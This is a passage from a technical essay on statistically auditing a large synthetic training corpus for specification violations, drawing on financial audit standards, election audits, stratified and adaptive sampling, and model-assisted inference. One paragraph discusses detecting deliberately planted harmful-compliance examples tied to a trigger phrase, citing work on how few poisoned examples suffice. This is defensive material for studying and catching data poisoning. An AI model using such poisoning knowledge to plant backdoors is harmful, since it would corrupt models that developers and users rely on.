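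In the same experiments, Lin and colleagues also tried a Bayesian interval, which is not a confidence sequence, on the Kenyan data. They checked it repeatedly and stopped when it was narrow enough. The interval contained the true value at the stopping point in 96 of 100 runs. But in 29 of the 100 runs it excluded the true value at one or more checks, so someone who stopped at a different time could easily have reported a wrong interval.

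### Causes of deviations and nonsampling risk

Under AS 2315, auditors should consider the cause of each deviation, such as carelessness, a misunderstood instruction or fraud, as well as the number of deviations. Fraud ordinarily calls for a broader investigation than an honest mistake, because a person who falsifies one record may have falsified and hidden others.

This habit would improve audits of training data. Suppose reviewers read 5,320 examples and find two violations, so the corpus passes the inspection plan with an acceptance number of two. If the violations are unrelated errors by the generating model, the developer can reasonably accept the result. But if both are answers that comply with harmful requests containing the same odd phrase, someone may have planted them. At that rate the corpus would contain about 750 such examples, three times as many as Souly and colleagues needed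 to plant a behaviour. The developer should search the entire corpus for the phrase and find out who could have changed the file.

The pipeline has to record the seed prompt, template, model version and filter result for every example so that reviewers can trace a violation to a broken template, an ambiguous clause or a filter failure. Finding the cause doesn't justify leaving the violation out of the count. Auditors are sometimes tempted to call an error an anomaly and not project it to the rest of the account. One firm in the survey by Christensen and colleagues forbids this, while another lets the audit team decide without consulting anyone outside the team.

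Auditors also separate sampling risk from nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion because the sample differs from the whole, and a larger sample reduces it. Nonsampling risk covers every other reason for a wrong conclusion. For example, a reviewer might not recognise a violation, or the developer might choose a procedure that can't find it. Nonsampling risk would remain even if people read all 2,000,000 examples.

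As an example of an unsuitable procedure, the PCAOB describes an auditor asking customers to confirm the debts on a company's books. This won't reveal debts that the company never recorded, however many customers reply. Sampling a corpus likewise can't reveal what the generator failed to write. If no example covers a parent who doesn't know the child's weight, reviewers could approve every dosing example and never notice the gap. To find it, they would have to list the situations the specification covers and check whether the corpus contains each one.

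According to the AICPA, no sampling method can measure nonsampling risk. The PCAOB says good planning and supervision can make it negligible. That seems too optimistic for judgements about model behaviour, because even careful readers disagree about them, so a developer should measure reviewers' errors separately. The PCAOB has amended its paragraph on nonsampling risk, effective December 15, 2026. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year* lists the change among the amendments that accompany a new standard on audit firms' quality control.

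### Where the analogy fails

An auditor can usually compare a recorded amount with something outside the ledger, such as a bank statement or a reply from the customer. A reviewer of training data has only the example and the specification, which may allow more than one reading. Lin and colleagues treat the expert's label as the truth but acknowledge that experts make mistakes. Assuming the label is correct is fairly safe for a clause about a child's weight, but less so for one about warmth or balance.

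If an audit suggests that customers owe a company $13,000 less than its books show, the company can investigate and reduce the total. But a developer who estimates that a corpus contains 1,000 violations can't remove them without knowing which examples they are.

The most serious difference is that monetary errors can be added together, while the harm from training examples may not be additive. A $10,000 error is ten times as large as a $1,000 error, but a violation in a 2,000-token story isn't necessarily worse than one in a 50-token answer about medicine. Suppose each dosing example appears only once in training and has 50 tokens, while every other example has 500. A token-weighted sample of 3,000 examples would have about a 6% chance of including any of the 400 dosing violations, compared with 45% for a simple random sample. The number of times an example is repeated is probably a better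 guide to its influence than its length, but training on one example 20 times may not have the same effect as training on 20 different ones.

Token weights therefore work better for clauses about qualities of a whole answer, such as tone, than for clauses that a single sentence can break. For clauses that a single sentence can break, the developer can ignore an example's length and set its chance of selection by how often it is repeated and how serious a violation would be.

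## Sampling clause by clause and by shared origin

A generator can mishandle one clause and follow the other 49, so the clause an example falls under is often a better guide to how closely to sample it than its length or repetition. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the corpus into parts, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Here, the examples for each clause form one stratum.

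### A separate sample for each clause

As in the earlier calculation, a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 400 dosing violations requires about 15,000 examples from the whole corpus but only 29 from the dosing clause. The developer doesn't know in advance which clause has the fault, but can sample 29 examples from every clause, which takes 1,450 examples and 48 hours of work. This gives at least a 95% chance of finding a violation in any given clause with a violation rate of 10% or more.

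Stratifying allows a smaller sample only because the violations are concentrated. If the same 400 violations were spread evenly through the corpus, a sample of 1,450 examples would have about a 25% chance of including one, with or without strata.

When all 29 examples for a clause are acceptable, the 95% upper bound on that clause's violation rate is about 10%. Each of the 50 bounds has a 5% risk of being wrong. If every clause had a violation rate of 10%, two or three of the 50 samples would contain no violations on average. For all 50 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each must have a confidence of 0.95^(1/50), or about 99.9%. Keeping each bound at about 10% then takes 66 examples per clause, or 3,300 in total.

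Whether the larger sample is necessary depends on how the developer will use the results. If a single violation found in any clause's sample is enough to reject the whole corpus, 29 examples per clause are enough, because a corpus with even one clause at 10% would fail at least 95% of the time. This rule is strict, since a corpus with a violation rate of 0.1% in every clause would pass only 23% of the time. If the developer instead keeps the clauses that pass and regenerates the rest, each bad clause could pass by chance, so 66 examples per clause are needed. The same correction would raise the earlier plan with three tolerable rates from 22,430 examples to about 51,500.

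### Dividing a fixed amount of reading

Suppose the developer can afford 3,000 reviews. There are several standard ways to divide them:

- Proportional allocation gives each clause the same share of the sample as it has of the corpus.
- Equal allocation gives every clause 60.
- Neyman allocation makes each clause's sample proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results, which for a violation rate p is √(p(1 − p)). Large clauses and clauses with many violations get more.
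- Severity weighting gives more to clauses whose violations do more harm.

The table assumes that the largest clause governs 300,000 examples, that no other clause governs more than 200,000, and that violating the largest clause only makes an answer less useful. The Neyman row uses guessed violation rates of 10% for the dosing clause and 0.1% for the others. The severity row divides the reviews in the same proportions as the three-rate plan.

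| Allocation | Dosing examples read | Chance of including a dosing violation | Corpus-wide upper bound if every sample is clean | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 6 | 47% | 0.10% | Bounding the corpus-wide rate |
| Neyman | 56 | 99.7% | 0.10% | Estimating the corpus-wide rate precisely |
| Equal | 60 | 99.8% | 0.73% | Giving every clause the same check |
| By severity | 400 | Almost 100% | 3.1% | Protecting against the worst harms |
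| 29 per clause, the rest proportional | 32 | 97% | 0.17% | Covering every clause and the corpus |

Proportional allocation is barely better than a simple random sample at finding the dosing violations. Neyman allocation does very well, but only because the guess was right. With a guess of 0.1% for every clause, it would have been the same as proportional allocation. *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims* notes that auditors rarely know the standard deviations Neyman allocation requires, and that many prefer proportional allocation because it is simpler. A small pilot sample can make matters worse, because if it contains no violations of a clause, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula assigns that clause no further reading.

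For a first audit, the last row is probably the best choice. It gives every clause a minimum sample size and still yields a useful bound for the whole corpus. Auditors can then raise the minimum for a few clauses whose violations would be especially dangerous.

### From clause results to a rate for the corpus

Unless the allocation is proportional, the developer can't simply pool the samples. Suppose that under equal allocation reviewers find six violations among the 60 dosing examples and none elsewhere. Six in 3,000 is 0.2%, ten times the true rate, because the sample contains far more dosing examples than the corpus does. The correct estimate weights each clause's result:

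p̂ = W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂ + … + W₅₀p̂₅₀

Each W is a clause's share of the corpus, and each p̂ is the share of violations in that clause's sample. The dosing clause contributes 0.002 × 10%, so the estimate is 0.02%, which is correct.

The uncertainty is harder to calculate. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing AI benchmarks, uses the textbook variance for a stratified sample, the sum of W²(1 − f)s²/n over the strata. Here W is the stratum's share of the corpus, f is the fraction of the stratum that was sampled, n is the sample size and s² is the variance of the sample's results. In this example, the formula gives a 95% interval from 0.005% to 0.035%. But the 49 clean samples each add zero to the variance, as if those clauses had no violations anywhere in the corpus. Even after 60 clean examples, the largest clause alone could have a violation rate of 4.9%, and those violations would make up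 0.73% of the corpus.

*CleanScore* also reports a cautious interval that is valid at any sample size. For yes-or-no verdicts on 3,000 examples sampled under proportional allocation, its margin would be about 2.5 percentage points, far too wide for a tolerable rate of 0.1%. *Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean* (Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, 2024) shows that the usual t-test for stratified samples has a weakness similar to that of the textbook interval. When nearly every item is correct and a few are badly wrong, the test can lead to false assurance more often than its stated 5%.

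A simple and valid alternative is to calculate an upper bound for each clause at 99.9% confidence and take the weighted average of the bounds. With 60 clean examples per clause, each bound is 10.8%, so the corpus-wide bound is also 10.8%. This is far too cautious, because it allows for every clause having a violation rate of 10.8% at once. If 50 clauses all had rates that high, their samples would almost never all be clean.

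### How election auditors combine strata

Election auditors in Colorado had a harder version of this problem. Most counties there have machines that keep a record of each ballot, which auditors can compare with the paper. In the others, auditors can only look at the votes on a sample of ballots, which takes many more ballots. Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)*, treat the two groups of counties as strata and combine them like this:

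1. Suppose the announced winner actually lost. The errors in the two strata must then add up to at least the announced margin.
2. Pick one way of splitting that error, such as 30% in the first stratum and 70% in the second.
3. For each stratum, calculate a P-value, the probability of a sample at least as reassuring as the actual one if the stratum contained its share of the error.
4. Combine the two P-values by calculating −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂) and comparing it with a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom.
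5. Repeat this for every possible split and keep the largest combined P-value. The audit can stop if even that one is below the risk limit, such as 5%.

In one simulated contest with 110,000 ballots and a 1.8% margin, a sample of 1,200 ballots confirmed the result at a 10% risk limit in 94% of runs. Checking votes without machine records would have taken about 14,000 ballots. In another simulation, the candidates had tied, although the announced margin was just over 1%. After 1,500 ballots, the largest P-value was above 25%, so the audit correctly continued.

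The same reasoning applies to a corpus in which an old template produced 1,900,000 examples and a new one produced 100,000. Suppose the developer will tolerate 2,000 violations, or 0.1%, and reviewers find none in 2,500 old examples and 1,000 new ones. Because both samples are clean, the developer can skip step 4 and multiply the two probabilities of a clean sample. The chance of this result would be about 0.001% if the 2,000 violations were split equally between the templates, but 7.2% if they were all in the old template's output. Because 7.2% exceeds the 5% risk limit, the audit can't stop yet. Reviewers have already read about 500 more examples than a simple random sample would have required, but extra reading in one stratum doesn't make up for too little in another, so they need to read 345 more from the old template.

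Later methods can draw stronger conclusions from the same samples. SUITE measured a risk of 3.7% in a 2018 pilot audit in Kalamazoo, Michigan. Spertus and Stark (2022) combined the strata differently in *Sweeter than SUITE* and reduced this to 0.3%. Their rule for choosing which stratum to sample next also cut the work by up to 74% in their examples. They also simulated an audit with a stratum for each of California's 58 counties, so using fifty clauses as strata is feasible. However, Spertus, Sridhar and Stark found some of the more powerful methods too slow to compute for more than two or three strata.

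### Examples that several clauses govern

Real examples often fall under several clauses, not just one as assumed so far. A question about a child's medicine might fall under clauses about dosing, tone, privacy and length. Wang and colleagues aim each SpecAlign seed prompt at one rule, but every rule in the specification applies to the answer.

American ballots have the same structure, because one card can contain a national contest and several local ones. Glazer, Spertus and Stark (2020), in *More style, less work*, point out that if a contest appears on a fraction f of the cards, sampling from all cards takes about 1/f times as many as sampling only the relevant ones. The dosing clause governs 1/500 of the corpus, which is why 29 examples become about 15,000. They recommend a technique called consistent sampling, which lets one card count towards several contests. Applied to a corpus, it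 has three steps:

1. Give every example a random number.
2. For each clause, list the 29 examples with the lowest numbers among those it governs.
3. Read every listed example once, and judge it under each clause whose list includes it.

Each list is a simple random sample of that clause's examples. If ten clauses applied to every example, reviewers could make the 1,450 judgements on as few as 145 examples, though each example would take longer to judge. Rare clauses would increase the number of examples needed. An example that reviewers read for the dosing clause counts towards the tone clause only if it is also on the tone list. If all the dosing examples counted, medical conversations would dominate the estimate for tone.

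In *Stylish Risk-Limiting Audits in Practice*, Glazer, Spertus and Stark (2023) applied the method to all 181 contests in the 2020 election in Orange County, California. The method needed about 20,100 ballot cards, while sampling without regard to contests would have required counting all 3,094,308.

The weighted estimate for the whole corpus still requires strata that don't overlap, since an example that breaks two clauses counts as one violation. The developer can assign each example to the stratum for the rarest clause that governs it.

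### Clauses that conflict or have few examples

Two clauses can require opposite things. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests that force a model to choose between such clauses. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its computing costs. An answer can hardly both follow that instruction and be candid about the uncertainty. When five OpenAI models gave very different answers to a request, all five violated OpenAI's specification 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% when their answers were similar. Many of the requests that every model failed exposed contradictions or ambiguities in the specification.

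When two clauses conflict, the developer should decide which takes precedence before anyone reads the sample. SpecAlign uses a fixed order that puts rules about earlier stages of a request first, then prohibitions, then encouragements. Without an order, reviewers may count every possible answer to a request as a violation when clauses conflict, and regenerating the answer won't help. Pairs of clauses known to conflict should have their own strata, because a general sample may contain few such cases. Fifty clauses form 1,225 pairs, but most of them will never conflict.

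When a clause governs very few examples, it is better to read them all than to sample. If there are 40, a sample of 21 with no violations is enough to rule out a 10% violation rate. Reading the other 19 takes less than 40 more minutes and removes the sampling risk entirely. Under the health insurance plan, auditors likewise check every extremely large claim and keep these claims out of the statistical sample. But if a clause governs only three examples, the model may not learn it from so few, even if all three are acceptable.

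### Wrong clause tags

All of this depends on knowing which clauses govern each example. The pipeline usually records this as a tag, but tags can be wrong. In this corpus, a 1% error rate would mean 20,000 mistagged examples, five times as many as the dosing clause governs.

Suppose half of the 400 dosing violations are tagged with a general health clause, along with 100,000 other examples. Among the 3,800 examples still tagged as dosing, the violation rate falls to 5.3%, and the chance that a sample of 29 includes a violation falls from 95% to 79%. The other 200 violations make up only 0.2% of the health stratum, so a sample of 29 from that stratum has about a 6% chance of including one.

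Tagging errors may also be related to the violations. A model that reads the whole example before assigning tags can easily recognise a dosing case if the response asks for the child's weight, but may tag it as general advice if the response never mentions weight. In the worst case, every violation is in the wrong stratum and the dosing sample contains none. Assigning tags from the prompt alone reduces this risk. The developer can also search the other strata for words such as "child" and "dose" and send a random sample of the matches to reviewers.

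Wrong tags don't invalidate the corpus-wide bound, as long as the developer keeps each example in the stratum it was drawn from when calculating the weights. They do make conclusions about individual clauses less reliable.

Election auditors guard against the equivalent problem by using voter records to set an independent upper limit on the number of cards that can contain each contest. If the machine records list fewer cards, the auditors add "phantom" cards to make up the difference, and count any sampled phantom in the way that casts the most doubt on the announced result. A developer could similarly compare the tags with the generation log. If 4,000 examples written for the dosing clause survived filtering and only 3,600 have its tag, the developer should treat the missing 400 as violations until someone finds them.

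### Adding language, topic and generator version

A corpus can be divided by language or generator version as well as by clause. A generator may follow the dosing clause in English but break it in Portuguese, and a new version may introduce a fault. A model's suspicion scores can also define strata.

Combining these divisions quickly produces too many cells. Fifty clauses, 10 languages, 20 topics and three generator versions make 30,000 combinations, with an average of 67 examples in each. Reading 29 examples from every cell would mean reading 870,000 in total, which would take 29,000 hours. Many cells would be empty or nearly so, and a slant confined to one of them could easily be missed.

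The developer can instead require 29 examples for each clause, each language, each topic and each version, which makes 83 groups and at most 2,407 examples. Consistent sampling reduces the number further because each example counts towards several groups. This plan can miss a fault that occurs only in a particular combination, so the developer should also sample the most worrying combinations directly. For example, checking the dosing clause in all ten languages takes 290 examples.

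*Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (2018) advises using as few strata as possible, because fewer strata generally mean auditing fewer ballots. This suits an audit that needs one overall conclusion. A developer who needs a conclusion about each clause has to accept more strata, but has no reason to add a division that wouldn't change any decision.

### Clusters and the design effect

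A stratum is a group that the developer always samples from. A cluster is a group of examples with a common origin, such as one seed prompt, and the sample may include only some of the clusters. If a seed prompt causes the generator to make a mistake, many of the examples from that seed are likely to contain it, so the reviewer learns less from the second example than from the first.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. It is 0 if examples from the same seed are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are all acceptable or all violations. When reviewers read m examples from each cluster, the design effect is

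1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits this measure to the statistician Leslie Kish. With 10 examples from each seed and a correlation of 0.5 between examples from the same seed, the design effect is 5.5. Reading 3,000 examples from 300 seeds then provides about as much information as reading 545 independent examples, and the margin of error is 2.3 times as wide as it would be with 3,000 independent examples.

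Published correlations vary widely. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of questions generated from maintenance rules, answers to questions from the same rule had an average correlation of about 0.9. With about 45 questions per rule, the design effect was around 40, so the whole benchmark carried as much information as about 130 independent questions. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. Both figures describe how models performed on tests, and the correlation between violations in a training corpus could be quite different, so the developer should measure it in a pilot sample.

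Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes similar calculations for safety tests with no failures, assuming that the trials are approximately independent. When they aren't, putting an effective sample size into the formula for clean samples gives only a rough bound, because the same correlation can correspond to different bounds. Suppose 3,000 clean examples come from 300 seeds, ten from each, and examples from the same seed have a correlation of about 0.5. If a few seeds are faulty and half of the examples from each are violations, the sample gives the same bound as 600 independent examples. If the faulty seeds instead range from slightly to almost entirely bad, it can give the same bound as about 880. It is safer to count each seed as one observation. If the samples of ten from all 300 seeds are clean, at most about 1% of seeds would produce a violation in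 such a sample.

A simple random sample of individual examples bounds the violation rate of the corpus it came from, however strongly the examples cluster. Clustering reduces the information in a sample when reviewers draw whole clusters or several examples from each chosen cluster, or when the developer extends the conclusion to future output.

Norris (2018), in *Sample Design for Audit Populations*, compares a set of records awaiting audit to a coin that has already been tossed. The errors are fixed but unknown. A developer who plans to generate more data is asking about future tosses. Suppose all 2,000,000 examples came from only 200 seeds, and a simple random sample of 2,995 is clean. The 0.1% bound holds for this corpus, but the sample is evidence about only 200 seeds. Up to about 1.5% of new seeds could be faulty, and a corpus generated from them could have a much higher violation rate.

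Survey organisations sample in clusters to reduce interviewers' travel between towns. Text files require no travel, so the developer should usually read one example from each of 3,000 seeds rather than ten from each of 300. Reading more than one per seed can be better when related examples are quicker to read together. If the first example from a seed takes two minutes and each further one takes 30 seconds, with a within-seed correlation of 0.5, reading two per seed provides about 7% more information per hour than reading one, while reading ten provides much less.

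### Using shared origin to find more violations

Once reviewers have found a violation, they can use its origin to decide where to look next. Ecologists use this idea to count rare plants and animals that live in groups. *A mixture model for rare and clustered populations under adaptive cluster sampling* (2014) explains that most ordinary samples of such a population consist mainly of empty squares on the map. In adaptive cluster sampling, which Steven Thompson introduced in 1990, researchers start with a random sample, search the neighbouring squares whenever they find something, and continue outwards until they find no more.

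In a corpus, the neighbours are examples from the same seed or template. Suppose the 4,000 dosing examples come from 80 seeds with 50 examples each, and all 400 violations come from eight of those seeds. A random sample of 29 contains about three violations on average, from two or three of the faulty seeds. If reviewers then read everything else from those seeds, they will have found about 122 violations after reading about 148 examples in total, compared with about 15 violations in an ordinary random sample of the same size.

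If the faulty seeds have something else in common, such as a template that mentions a school nurse, reviewers can use it to find the remaining seeds. SpecAlign's planner also reuses ideas from earlier successful attacks, so one bad idea can spread across seeds. Reviewers can trace that spread only if the pipeline records which earlier attacks each new plan used.

A simple average that includes the extra examples would overstate the violation rate. In this case, it would give 82% (122 violations in 148 examples) for a clause whose true rate is 10%. Thompson's estimator uses only the initial random sample, but replaces each result with the average for its network. *Better understanding of the multivariate hypergeometric distribution* (2021) defines a network as a group in which selecting any member leads to all the others. When verdicts are yes or no and linked violations form the network,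 that average is always one or zero, so the estimate is the same as the one from the initial sample. Reading the extra examples then helps reviewers find violations to repair and identify the cause, but doesn't make the estimate more precise. It can make the estimate more precise when reviewers score severity, because the scores vary within a network.

Adaptive sampling has practical drawbacks too. *Adaptive two-stage sequential double sampling* (2018) mentions the difficulty of defining neighbourhoods and the lack of control over the final sample size. A good generation log solves the first problem. For the second, the developer can limit the follow-up to perhaps 50 examples per seed and, if most of those are violations, regenerate everything from that seed. The method also does nothing until the initial sample contains a violation. With an initial sample of 3,000 examples from the whole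 corpus, reviewers would have no dosing violation to follow 55% of the time, so the initial sample should be stratified by clause.

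## Using model scores to choose what people read

A model can direct reviewers to likely violations before they have found any, whereas adaptive sampling can do so only after the initial sample has turned one up. The developer has the model score all 2,000,000 examples by how likely each is to break the specification, and reviewers then read a larger share of the high-scoring examples than of the rest.

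Suppose the score works well, and the top-scoring 1% of the corpus, or 20,000 examples, contains 320 of the 400 dosing violations. The violation rate there is 1.6%, 80 times the rate in the whole corpus. A reviewer who reads these examples in random order will find a violation after about 60 examples on average, or two hours. A reviewer who reads at random from the whole corpus would need about 5,000 examples, or nearly 170 hours.

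### Correcting for unequal chances of selection

This kind of sample overrepresents part of the corpus, as equal samples from each clause do, so reviewers can't estimate the overall violation rate by simply pooling the results. Suppose they read 500 random examples from the top 1% and 2,500 from the other 1,980,000, and find eight violations, all in the top group. Pooling gives eight in 3,000, or 0.27%, which is about 13 times the true rate.

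The remedy is to weight each violation by the inverse of its chance of selection. An example in the top group had a 1 in 40 chance (500 in 20,000), so each violation found there stands for 40 in the corpus. The eight found stand for 320, a rate of 0.016%. An example in the lower group had a 1 in 792 chance, so a violation found there would have stood for 792.

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952. If πᵢ is the chance that the sample includes example i, the estimated number of violations in the corpus is

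T = sum of 1/πᵢ over the violations in the sample

The older Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, from 1943, is for samples in which the same example can come up more than once. If pᵢ is the chance of selecting example i on a single draw, and there are n draws, the estimate is

T = (1/n) × sum of 1/pᵢ over the violations drawn

When the sample is a small part of the corpus, the two give nearly the same answer. Both also let each example have its own chance of selection, so the developer doesn't have to group the scores.

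Both estimators are unbiased, which means they are right on average over many samples, but a single estimate can be far off. In this example, about nine samples in ten contain no violation from the lower group, and their estimates centre on 320. The rest usually contain one, and their estimates are around 1,110. The average over all samples is 400.

### Pinterest's daily sample

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that Pinterest has run every day for more than a year. It estimates what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy. Each item has a sampling weight:

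w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the item's number of views that day, and s is a risk score from the company's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and scores affect an item's chance of selection. If both are zero, every item has the same chance. Pinterest sets both to 1, so an item's chance is roughly proportional to its views times its score. The small constant ε keeps every item selectable, however low its score. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median.

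The score affects only which items are selected. A separate language model labels them, and people check a random sample of its labels. The system typically samples 10,000 to 100,000 items a day, depending on the policy. Because it records where each sampled item's views came from, the same sample also provides estimates by country, part of the site and age of content.

The system draws its sample in one pass through the data. For each item, it generates a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −ln(U)/w, and keeps the items with the smallest results. A developer could sample a corpus file the same way, using the number of training repetitions instead of views.

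In three policy areas, the scores made violations 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as common in the sample as selection by views alone. The cost is that the weights become uneven, so a few items can dominate the estimate. Pinterest tracks this with the effective sample size:

ESS = (sum of a)² / (sum of a²)

Here a is an item's views divided by its chance of selection. For a corpus where every example counts equally, a is the inverse of that chance. When a is the same for every sampled item, the effective sample size equals the actual one. The 3,000 reviews in the example above have an effective sample size of about 2,550.

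Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and drew samples of 10,000. Raising the exponent γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the spread of the estimates by 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the spread by about another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the actual size. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the spread was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few low-scoring items had very large weights. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest exponent that yields enough violations.

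In another simulation, the scores became less accurate over time. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, but the spread of the estimates grew by 27% under moderate drift and 63% under severe drift. The effective sample size barely changed, since it depends on the weights and not on where the violations are. Pinterest's dashboards therefore also show how many violations each sample contains.

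These simulations test the score under favorable conditions. Violations scored 0.8 on average and acceptable items 0.2. Even under severe drift, the averages were 0.5 and 0.29. No group of violations consistently scored near zero, as a group would if the scoring model failed to recognize that kind of violation.

A floor as low as the one in the simulations, where ε was one millionth, would give such a group little protection. Suppose the 80 dosing violations outside the top 1% have a twentieth of the average weight. In a sample of 3,000, each has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of selection, and the chance of including at least one of the 80 is 0.6%. Drawing half the sample without regard to score sets a safer floor. Every example then has at least half the chance of selection it has in a simple random sample, and each violation found counts as at most about 1,330 violations in the estimate.

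### A worked case from translation

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) used scores to divide 46,479 translations into strata. Three language models had each translated the same 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali into English. The score was higher when a passage had unusual wording, when a translation differed from the other two models' versions, and when its meaning seemed far from the original by an automatic measure.

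Metzger selected 3,000 translations for labelling, taking the 500 with the highest scores and 500 from each of five lower score bands. Three other language models, with a published human translation for reference, labelled each one by majority vote as containing a major error or not.

| Stratum by score | Translations | Labelled | Major errors found | Each stands for | Estimated major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
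| Top 500 | 500 | 500 | 140 | 1 | 140 |
| Rest of the top 20% | 8,796 | 500 | 23 | 17.6 | 405 |
| 20% to 40% | 9,296 | 500 | 17 | 18.6 | 316 |
| 40% to 60% | 9,296 | 500 | 7 | 18.6 | 130 |
| 60% to 80% | 9,296 | 500 | 11 | 18.6 | 205 |
| Bottom 20% | 9,295 | 500 | 9 | 18.6 | 167 |
| Total | 46,479 | 3,000 | 207 | | 1,363 |

The error rate was 28% in the top stratum and 6.9% across all 3,000 labelled translations. The weighted estimate for the full set, based on the panel's labels, is 2.9%, with a 95% interval from 2.3% to 3.5%. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of the translations himself and agreed with the panel on 72% of them.

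The score clearly identified a group with a high error rate, but that group held only about a tenth of the estimated errors. The whole top fifth by score held 40%. Below that, the score did little to predict errors, and the bottom fifth had a slightly higher error rate than the middle fifth. Someone who read only high-scoring translations would have missed most of the major errors.

### Prediction-powered inference

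Inverse weighting uses the model only to choose what people read. Prediction-powered inference also uses its verdicts on everything they don't read. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, have a model label the whole population and people label a small random sample. The sample shows how far off the model is, and the method subtracts that error:

estimated rate = model's rate in the corpus − (model's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

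The term in brackets is called the rectifier. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name of the difference estimator.

Suppose a clause about length applies to 200,000 examples, and a model marks 6.5% of them as violations. In a random sample of 1,000, the model marks 70 and people mark 60, with 55 in common. The model's rate in the sample is one percentage point too high, and subtracting that point from 6.5% gives an estimate of 5.5%. The margin of error is about 0.9 points and depends mainly on how often the model and the people disagree, which here is 20 times in 1,000. The human labels alone give 6.0% with a margin of 1.5 points. Matching the smaller margin with human labels alone would take about 2,800 reviews.

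A model's errors can differ from one kind of example to another. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that grades answers about the capital of France well but answers about the best way to cook a hamburger badly. Its method calculates a separate correction for each stratum and chooses how much weight to give the model there, where a weight of zero means using only the human labels. For a corpus, each clause could be a stratum, and the model's scores could count for more on a rule about a child's weight than on one about warmth.

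Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, send people more of the examples on which the model is unsure and rely on its predictions where it is confident. This works badly if the model's confidence is a poor guide to its errors. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that estimates can then be noisy and intervals wide. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, call the method brittle and replace its selection rule with a smoother one. The method Shekhar and colleagues use for financial audits has a similar safeguard, because it learns to ignore uninformative scores.

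It isn't clear that more complex ways of using scores improve much on simple stratified sampling. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on sets of model answers that people had already judged. The baseline method sorted the answers into ten bins by score, sampled each bin in proportion to its size, and averaged the human labels. Adding the best fixed correction based on the scores reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5% in the main tests. A robust active method beat the baseline for only four of 19 question-answering systems.

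A different method, which used a pilot sample to decide where to read more, reduced the error for 17 of the 19. But its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with the simple baseline, which also seems right for a corpus audit because it needs no pilot sample and a poor score can't make its estimate much worse.

### When violations are very rare

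In its basic form, prediction-powered inference narrows the confidence interval for the rate of a rare violation only if the model's labels differ from people's labels less often than the violation occurs. The length example met this condition, because the labels differed on 2% of examples and about 6% were violations. For the dosing violations, the model would have to mislabel fewer than 400 of the 2,000,000 examples.

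A model that flags the top 1% is far from that. It wrongly flags 19,680 acceptable examples and misses 80 violations, so its errors outnumber the violations by about 50 to one. The basic formula would give an interval about seven times as wide as the one from human labels alone. Even with the best possible weight, about 0.016, using the flags would narrow the interval by less than 1%. The flags do make violations easier to find, because violations are 80 times as common among flagged examples as in the whole corpus.

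The intervals can also be wrong, because the usual ones rely on the bell curve and so share the Wald interval's weakness near zero.

Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, found a severe case in credit card fraud data. Of the 142,404 transactions in the test set, 223 (about 0.16%) were fraudulent. They compared several methods over 1,000 runs each, with a budget of about 3,560 labels. When a model's predictions guided the selection, the 95% intervals of three methods contained the true rate in only 63%, 65% and 82% of runs. With uniform random selection, the intervals contained it in 92% of runs, whether or not the estimate used the model's predictions.

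The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. The guided methods seldom selected these, and a sample that misses them gives an estimate and a margin of error that are both too small. Wu and colleagues suspect that this worsened an existing problem, which is that even a uniform sample of that size would contain only five or six frauds. All three guided methods already used uniform selection for half of their sampling probability, so a generous floor doesn't make the bell curve reliable. Fraud in this dataset was about eight times as common as violations are in the invented corpus.

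Exact binomial bounds avoid the problem, but they require every example to have the same chance of selection. A developer who samples by score can meet that condition by dividing the corpus into a few strata by score, sampling at random within each, and calculating a separate bound for each.

### The limit set by unflagged examples

If reviewers read 2,500 random examples from the 1,980,000 outside the top 1% and find no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate there is 0.12%. That rate would mean about 2,400 violations, six times as many as the whole corpus contains.

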